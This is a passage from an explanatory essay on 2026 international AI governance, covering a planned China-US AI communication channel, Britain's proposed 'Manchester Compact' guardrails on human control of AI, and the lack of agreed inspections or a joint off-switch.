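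*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that the two countries plan to open a channel for communicating about AI. It also reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. The channel could help in a crisis over sabotage, because a government with an unexplained datacentre failure could at least ask the other about it. But it does not let either government see the other's research before something goes wrong.

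Britain's proposal was broader. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. As the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
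- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third of these is closest to the verification that Hendrycks and colleagues want. But it covers developers rather than rival governments, and the announcement included no penalty for a country that refused to take part.

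None of these leaders gave fear of sabotage as a reason. Amodei and Burnham worried about AI escaping human control and about cyberattacks, and the summit's channel was for incidents. Governments might not admit to fearing sabotage, so their silence doesn't prove much. Still, concern about AI itself seems to have been enough to start these conversations before any government had publicly threatened a rival's datacentre. It may not be enough to persuade governments to let inspectors in. By early December, neither Washington nor Beijing had announced that it would accept foreign inspections or a joint off-switch.
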